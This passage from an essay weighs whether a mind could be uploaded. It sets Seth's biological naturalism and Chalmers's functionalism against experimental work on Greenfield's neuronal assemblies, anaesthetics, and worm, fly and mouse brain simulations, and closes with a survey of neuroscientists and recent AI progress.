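He also appeals to time. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026) quotes him pointing out that an algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, while a living thing has to resist decay continuously. But an algorithm running on an actual machine takes a definite time, and engineers can set its pace. His point therefore counts more against identifying a mind with an abstract algorithm than against a particular machine.

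Seth's critics mostly accept his biology and ask what it has to do with consciousness. Reichert (2025) asks this in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?* Brains differ from computers, but Seth needs to show that the difference matters. An online critique, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, quotes a commentary in which Matthias Michel notes that sponges, bacteria and yeast might also count as minimising free energy, the quantity that Seth's theory uses to link self-maintenance with prediction. People also digest food and fight infections without being aware of it. If self-maintenance is just as active where there is no experience, it can't be what distinguishes conscious processes from unconscious ones. It could still be necessary for consciousness, as oxygen is for human life, but Seth would need a separate argument for that. I think this is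 the most serious gap in his case.

Other critics doubt that the features on Seth's list belong only to living things. Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), describes an AI system that would produce itself in a minimal sense, and adds that he doesn't see why consciousness should require self-production. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes Seth's article as a counterweight to functionalism but sees a dilemma. If a biological naturalist names a specific property, engineers may soon build it into a machine. They already use predictive processing in AI, and they are building embodied robots and chips that work in continuous time. If the naturalist then falls back on whatever machines still lack, the theory only tracks the current limits of engineering.

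Seth can accept machines that acquire the property, since he says conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more lifelike. Kleiner's dilemma also gives little support to uploading, because an upload on an ordinary computer would only simulate self-production. Even sympathetic readers disagree about which property matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, defends a biological view but thinks Seth's reliance on predictive processing is probably a mistake.

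### From function to consciousness

If Chalmers is right that a program can reproduce the way neurons adapt, the upload would behave much as the person would have, but Greenfield could still deny that it was conscious. To answer her, Chalmers needs gradual replacement and the fading-qualia argument.

Seth raises two objections to that reasoning. Following the philosopher Ned Block, he says that it begs the question, because if consciousness depends on the material, the person's experience would change as the silicon went in. He adds that she might not notice, since people often miss changes in what they see. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, which is sceptical of computational functionalism, has good answers to both. Chalmers asks whether an attentive person whose faculties all work could be so wrong about her own experience, and finds it hard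 to believe, which doesn't require assuming that the material is irrelevant. Block has apparently changed his mind about this first objection. As for the second, the experiments on missed changes typically involve things people weren't attending to, whereas she could be staring at the apples.

Cao's objection is harder to dismiss. If silicon parts can't do everything neurons do, the person's behaviour might change during the replacement, and the puzzle about her unchanged reports would never arise. According to the same critique, this objection misses Chalmers's conclusion that two systems with the same functional organisation have the same kind of experience. He doesn't say which materials can have that organisation. The principle therefore survives, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to be uploaded into silicon if silicon can't have a brain's organisation.

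Chalmers also uses a looser standard when he defends the feasibility of uploading than when he defends the consciousness of the upload. For feasibility, he asks only for a simulation that approximates how the brain's essential components work, to within ordinary noise. His argument for consciousness starts from parts that preserve the brain's organisation exactly. A copy could fool the person's friends and still lack some of the organisation her experience depended on.

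## What experiments, simulations and AI systems show

Experiments can help determine how much of a brain's organisation a copy would need. Greenfield has run some relevant experiments herself, and in her talks she cites others, including a study of people learning the piano.

### Piano practice

Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1995), in *Modulation of muscle responses evoked by transcranial magnetic stimulation*, taught a one-handed, five-finger exercise to people who did not play the piano, who then practised it for two hours a day for five days. The researchers held a coil against the scalp and sent out magnetic pulses, which make the neurons underneath fire. If those neurons control a finger muscle, the finger twitches. They moved the coil around to map the part of the motor cortex that controlled the fingers. According to the summary in *Cortical Motor Circuits after Piano Training in Adulthood*,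 the area for the muscles used in the exercise grew over the five days. It did not grow in volunteers who came in for mapping every day but never practised.

In a second experiment, one group only imagined playing. After five days their maps had changed as much as those of people who had practised with their fingers. Their playing had improved less, to about the level the others had reached on the third day, but after a single two-hour session at the keyboard they played as well as the others. In *Mental practice modulates functional connectivity* (2022), Rannaud Monany, Lebon and colleagues also found that mental practice made people faster and more accurate, at tapping a sequence with their fingers. After the practice, the cerebellum inhibited the motor cortex less than before.

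These results support Greenfield's claim that experience keeps revising the brain, even when the experience is only a thought. They don't favour her theory of consciousness over its rivals, because nobody measured an assembly and every serious theory of learning predicts that practice changes the brain. They also don't show whether a computer could do the same. A program can generate its own practice examples and update its connection weights from them. Rannaud Monany and colleagues adopt the usual explanation of mental practice, which is itself computational. Networks in the cerebellum, which Greenfield said in 1997 does work like a computer, predict what a movement would feel like, and these predictions help to improve the skill.

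### Assemblies in slices of rat brain

Greenfield's group studies assemblies by staining brain tissue with a dye that fluoresces differently as the voltage across cell membranes changes. In *The Features and Functions of Neuronal Assemblies*, Badin, Fermani and Greenfield (2017) describe applying an electrical pulse lasting a tenth of a millisecond to slices of frontal cortex from seven rats. Activity spread outwards in a circle, peaked after six to eight milliseconds, and then faded slowly. Assemblies typically take about 300 milliseconds to fall to a fifth of their maximum, whereas a single nerve impulse lasts less than one millisecond.

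Badin and colleagues argue that signals passing from synapse to synapse can't explain this pattern. They simulated a sheet of neurons that communicated only through synapses, and the strongest activity appeared at the advancing edge, which is not what the slices showed. They suggest that two other processes contribute. One is volume transmission, in which chemicals such as dopamine diffuse through the tissue and affect many cells at once. The other is electrical contact through gap junctions, pores that join neighbouring cells directly. (They also propose self-sustaining electromagnetic waves, which is much more speculative.)

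If the group is right about diffusion and gap junctions, a map of chemical synapses leaves out processes that help determine how large an assembly grows. That is good evidence for Greenfield's complaint about wiring diagrams. But the group reached this conclusion by comparing tissue with a computer simulation, and hoped that combining all three processes would produce a realistic model. They therefore probably did not rule out a program that could reproduce what assemblies do.

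The evidence linking assemblies to consciousness is weaker. Badin and colleagues point out that assemblies last about as long as people take to become conscious of a stimulus, which they put at 270 milliseconds, and that anaesthetics slow assemblies down. They concede that each of their arguments is "relatively weak" alone, but say that together they hint at a possible link. They also mention that the same stimulus can produce less extensive assemblies in adult animals than in young ones, whereas Greenfield expects a lifetime of connections to produce larger ones. This doesn't refute her, because the stimulus was an electrical pulse, which means nothing to an animal and might not draw on those connections.

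Anaesthetics ought to provide a better test, because they remove consciousness. An earlier study by the group found that two anaesthetics, thiopental and propofol, changed assemblies in slices, while the painkillers morphine and gabapentin did not. Ghenciulescu, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *The Differential Impact of Three Different Anesthetics on Large-Scale Neuronal Activity*, with Greenfield as the senior author, tried pentobarbital, etomidate and ketamine on three regions of the rat brain, using six or seven slices for each drug and region. All three drugs altered the overall strength of the response, and the effect depended on the dose. The researchers fitted it with a standard equation for a drug binding to its target:

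effect = *B* × *X* / (*K* + *X*)

Here *X* is the concentration of the drug, *B* is its maximum effect, and *K* is the concentration that produces half the maximum. Tripling the concentration from *K* to 3*K* raises the effect only from a half to three-quarters of *B*. A modeller could use an equation like this to put brain chemistry into a program, but Ghenciulescu and colleagues warn that it is too simple, because an assembly arises from many interactions at once. The equation did not readily fit the data on how far the activity spread or how long it lasted. The three drugs, all anaesthetics, changed the duration in different directions.

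As Whitehead objected to the earlier films, a slice of rat brain is probably not conscious, so these experiments can't show that shrinking an assembly removes consciousness. Other explanations of anaesthesia also fit the data. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reviews evidence that anaesthetics mainly disrupt communication between regions, while local firing and responses to stimuli may continue. On that view, a smaller assembly could be a side effect. *General Anesthetic Conditions Induce Network Synchrony and Disrupt Sensory Processing* reports that a high dose of isoflurane made nearby neurons in the cortex of living mice fire more in step with each other. This fits poorly with a theory that links consciousness to how many neurons are active together, though synchrony and size differ. None of these studies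 changed the size of assemblies in an awake animal while leaving long-range communication alone, which a decisive experiment would have to do.

### The worm

Simulations of whole nervous systems are a more direct test of Greenfield's objection about copying. Her case depends on whether they can include plasticity, neuromodulators such as dopamine, and a body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) rated existing models on ten features, and none scored highly on all of them.

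The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published the first map of their connections in 1986. There are now about ten such maps from individual worms. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age. Greenfield often says that no two people have ever had the same brain, and this appears to be true of worms as well.

The most advanced worm model in the report is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The body's movements change what the simulated worm senses, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. The modellers checked their simulated neurons against electrical recordings from only five real ones, and set the synapse strengths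 by searching for values that reproduced recorded brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe no learning in BAAIWorm, and they say no worm simulation accounts for neuropeptides, small signalling proteins of which the worm has more than 300.

When Randi and colleagues stimulated individual neurons in living worms and measured the responses of others, across 23,433 pairs, signals often travelled differently from what would be expected from the wiring, partly because chemicals carried them outside the synapses. This is probably the best experimental support for Greenfield's view that chemistry has effects a connectome doesn't show. Modellers have begun to include this chemistry, though only very abstractly. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) treats 281 worm neurons as simple interacting units and adds a second network of connections for neuropeptides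 and a group of modulators that includes dopamine. The second network mostly changes the conditions under which the first switches between states, which is roughly what Greenfield meant by modulation.

Data are also scarce. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. To predict nine times as many steps ahead, they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even 300 neurons therefore require a lot of measurement, though nothing in the estimate suggests that they do anything a computer can't simulate.

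### The fly

Researchers have now mapped the whole brain and nerve cord of the adult fruit fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned one such map into a simulation of 172,433 cells with 35.7 million synapses. They wanted to know how much behaviour follows from the wiring alone, so they made the cells as simple as possible. Each has a voltage *v* and an input *g*, and the voltage changes according to

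20 ms × d*v*/d*t* = (*v*₀ − *v*) + *g*

The first term pulls the voltage back towards its resting value, *v*₀, of −52 millivolts, while the input pushes it away. If the voltage rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. When a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to *g* in the receiving neuron for every synapse between them, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory, and *g* then decays within milliseconds. With these values, a single impulse can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. Every neuron follows the same equation with the same constants, so the model leaves out almost all the chemistry that Greenfield talks about.

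In a simulated body, the fly still found its way around walls to 95% of the odour sources in nine arenas. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type each neuron had, it reached 18%. When they switched off its senses and replayed the original leg commands from a slightly rotated start, it reached 2%. The body and its feedback clearly matter, as Greenfield and Heylighen say, but here a simulated body was enough. However, a hand-written rule compared the odour on the left and right and turned the fly, and the network supplied only how strongly the odour attracted or repelled it.

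The model also included one form of plasticity. While the fly foraged, a signal representing dopamine weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But flies that received the signal without the odour also avoided the odour afterwards, so they had not learned an association. About two-thirds of the model's odour-coding cells fired with or without a smell, whereas in a real fly only 5 to 10% respond to a given smell. After the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of the strength implied by the map, the flies learned to avoid the odour only if training had paired it with the signal.

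Greenfield could fairly say that this signal is not dopamine. The researchers imposed it from outside, and it only controls when a few synapses weaken. The model has no other neuromodulation. Only seven of the 15 neural pathways that Minnick and colleagues tested behaved as they do in the animal. One failure is especially relevant to her group's work. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump passes its signal on largely through gap junctions, which the map does not record. In the model, the signal stopped at that neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand. In that case, at least, the model lacked a measurement that an ordinary program could use once somebody supplied it.

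Convincing movement can also be misleading. Minnick and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers used software trained to imitate real flies to connect a worm's wiring to a fly's body, and the body walked like a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) makes a similar complaint about the fly-brain videos that spread online in September 2026. The brain that seemed to play a video game had been overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input. He says nobody has uploaded a fly. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

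### The mouse

Researchers are much further from copying a mammal. The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons by hand. Researchers have built detailed models of mouse cortical circuits, but they had to infer much of the connectivity with algorithms, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the results as proofs of concept. Zanichelli and colleagues report no mouse model that, like the worm and fly models, reproduces an animal's behaviour in a body, and say that models in general still largely leave out neuromodulation.

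Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons would take one or two terabytes of memory, several times what one leading chip holds, but that one chip could already do the arithmetic fast enough. Recording brain activity is harder, because existing methods can follow only about a million neurons in a living mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, and miss most of the chemical signals. Greenfield's doubts about detail therefore look much stronger for mice, and presumably for people, than for flies.

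### What neuroscientists expect

Greenfield was the only neuroscientist in the 2012 symposium, but a later survey allows a comparison with others in her field. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists: 33 who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Of those who answered the question, 70.5% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, rather than in finer molecular detail. The majority view is close to Greenfield's definition of the mind as connections that experience has made personal.

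The neuroscientists were less sure that anyone could read those connections. When asked whether a snapshot of a whole brain, down to its individual biomolecules, would in theory be enough to read out at least one specific memory, 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. The survey then asked how likely it was that, in theory, a whole brain emulation could accurately reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40% if researchers had a structural map of that animal but recordings only from others of its species, and 62% if the recordings came from the same animal. The increase suggests that many respondents, like Greenfield, think structure leaves something out, but that they think measurement could supply some of it.

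The median respondent expected an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, roughly the pace Chalmers had guessed. Only 10.3% put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10%. If Greenfield thinks it is impossible, few respondents agree with her.

The sample may not represent the field. Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, although Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues offered them gift cards and did not reveal the detailed questions in the invitation. People who build computational models may also be more optimistic than other neuroscientists. One of the three authors works for a foundation that has an interest in the answer because it is devoted to biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. The survey defined emulation by behaviour and internal causes, so its results do not show whether respondents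 thought an emulation would be conscious.

### AI without a copied brain

Brain emulation has got as far as part of a worm and a simplified fly, while AI has advanced by the other route that Chalmers described, machine learning. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Erdős thought that, as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The corners of a square with sides of one unit, for example, give four such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof.

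This is a better test of understanding than asking a machine about Macbeth's candle, because no essay contained the answer to Erdős's question. Language models can explain the candle, but they have read many essays about the play, so Greenfield could compare them with her little brother reciting Shakespeare like a parrot. She might reply that the model still didn't understand its proof because it wasn't conscious. The proof can't show whether she is right, but if a machine can overturn an 80-year-old conjecture without understanding in her sense, then lacking such understanding would not stop machines from being highly intelligent. Nobody copied a brain to build the model, so its success isn't evidence about whether uploading would work.

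AI now also does some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that can do this kind of work, but AI's growing share of it doesn't show that each improvement will lead to another as large. Models are also better at some parts of the work than others. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert judgements 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.
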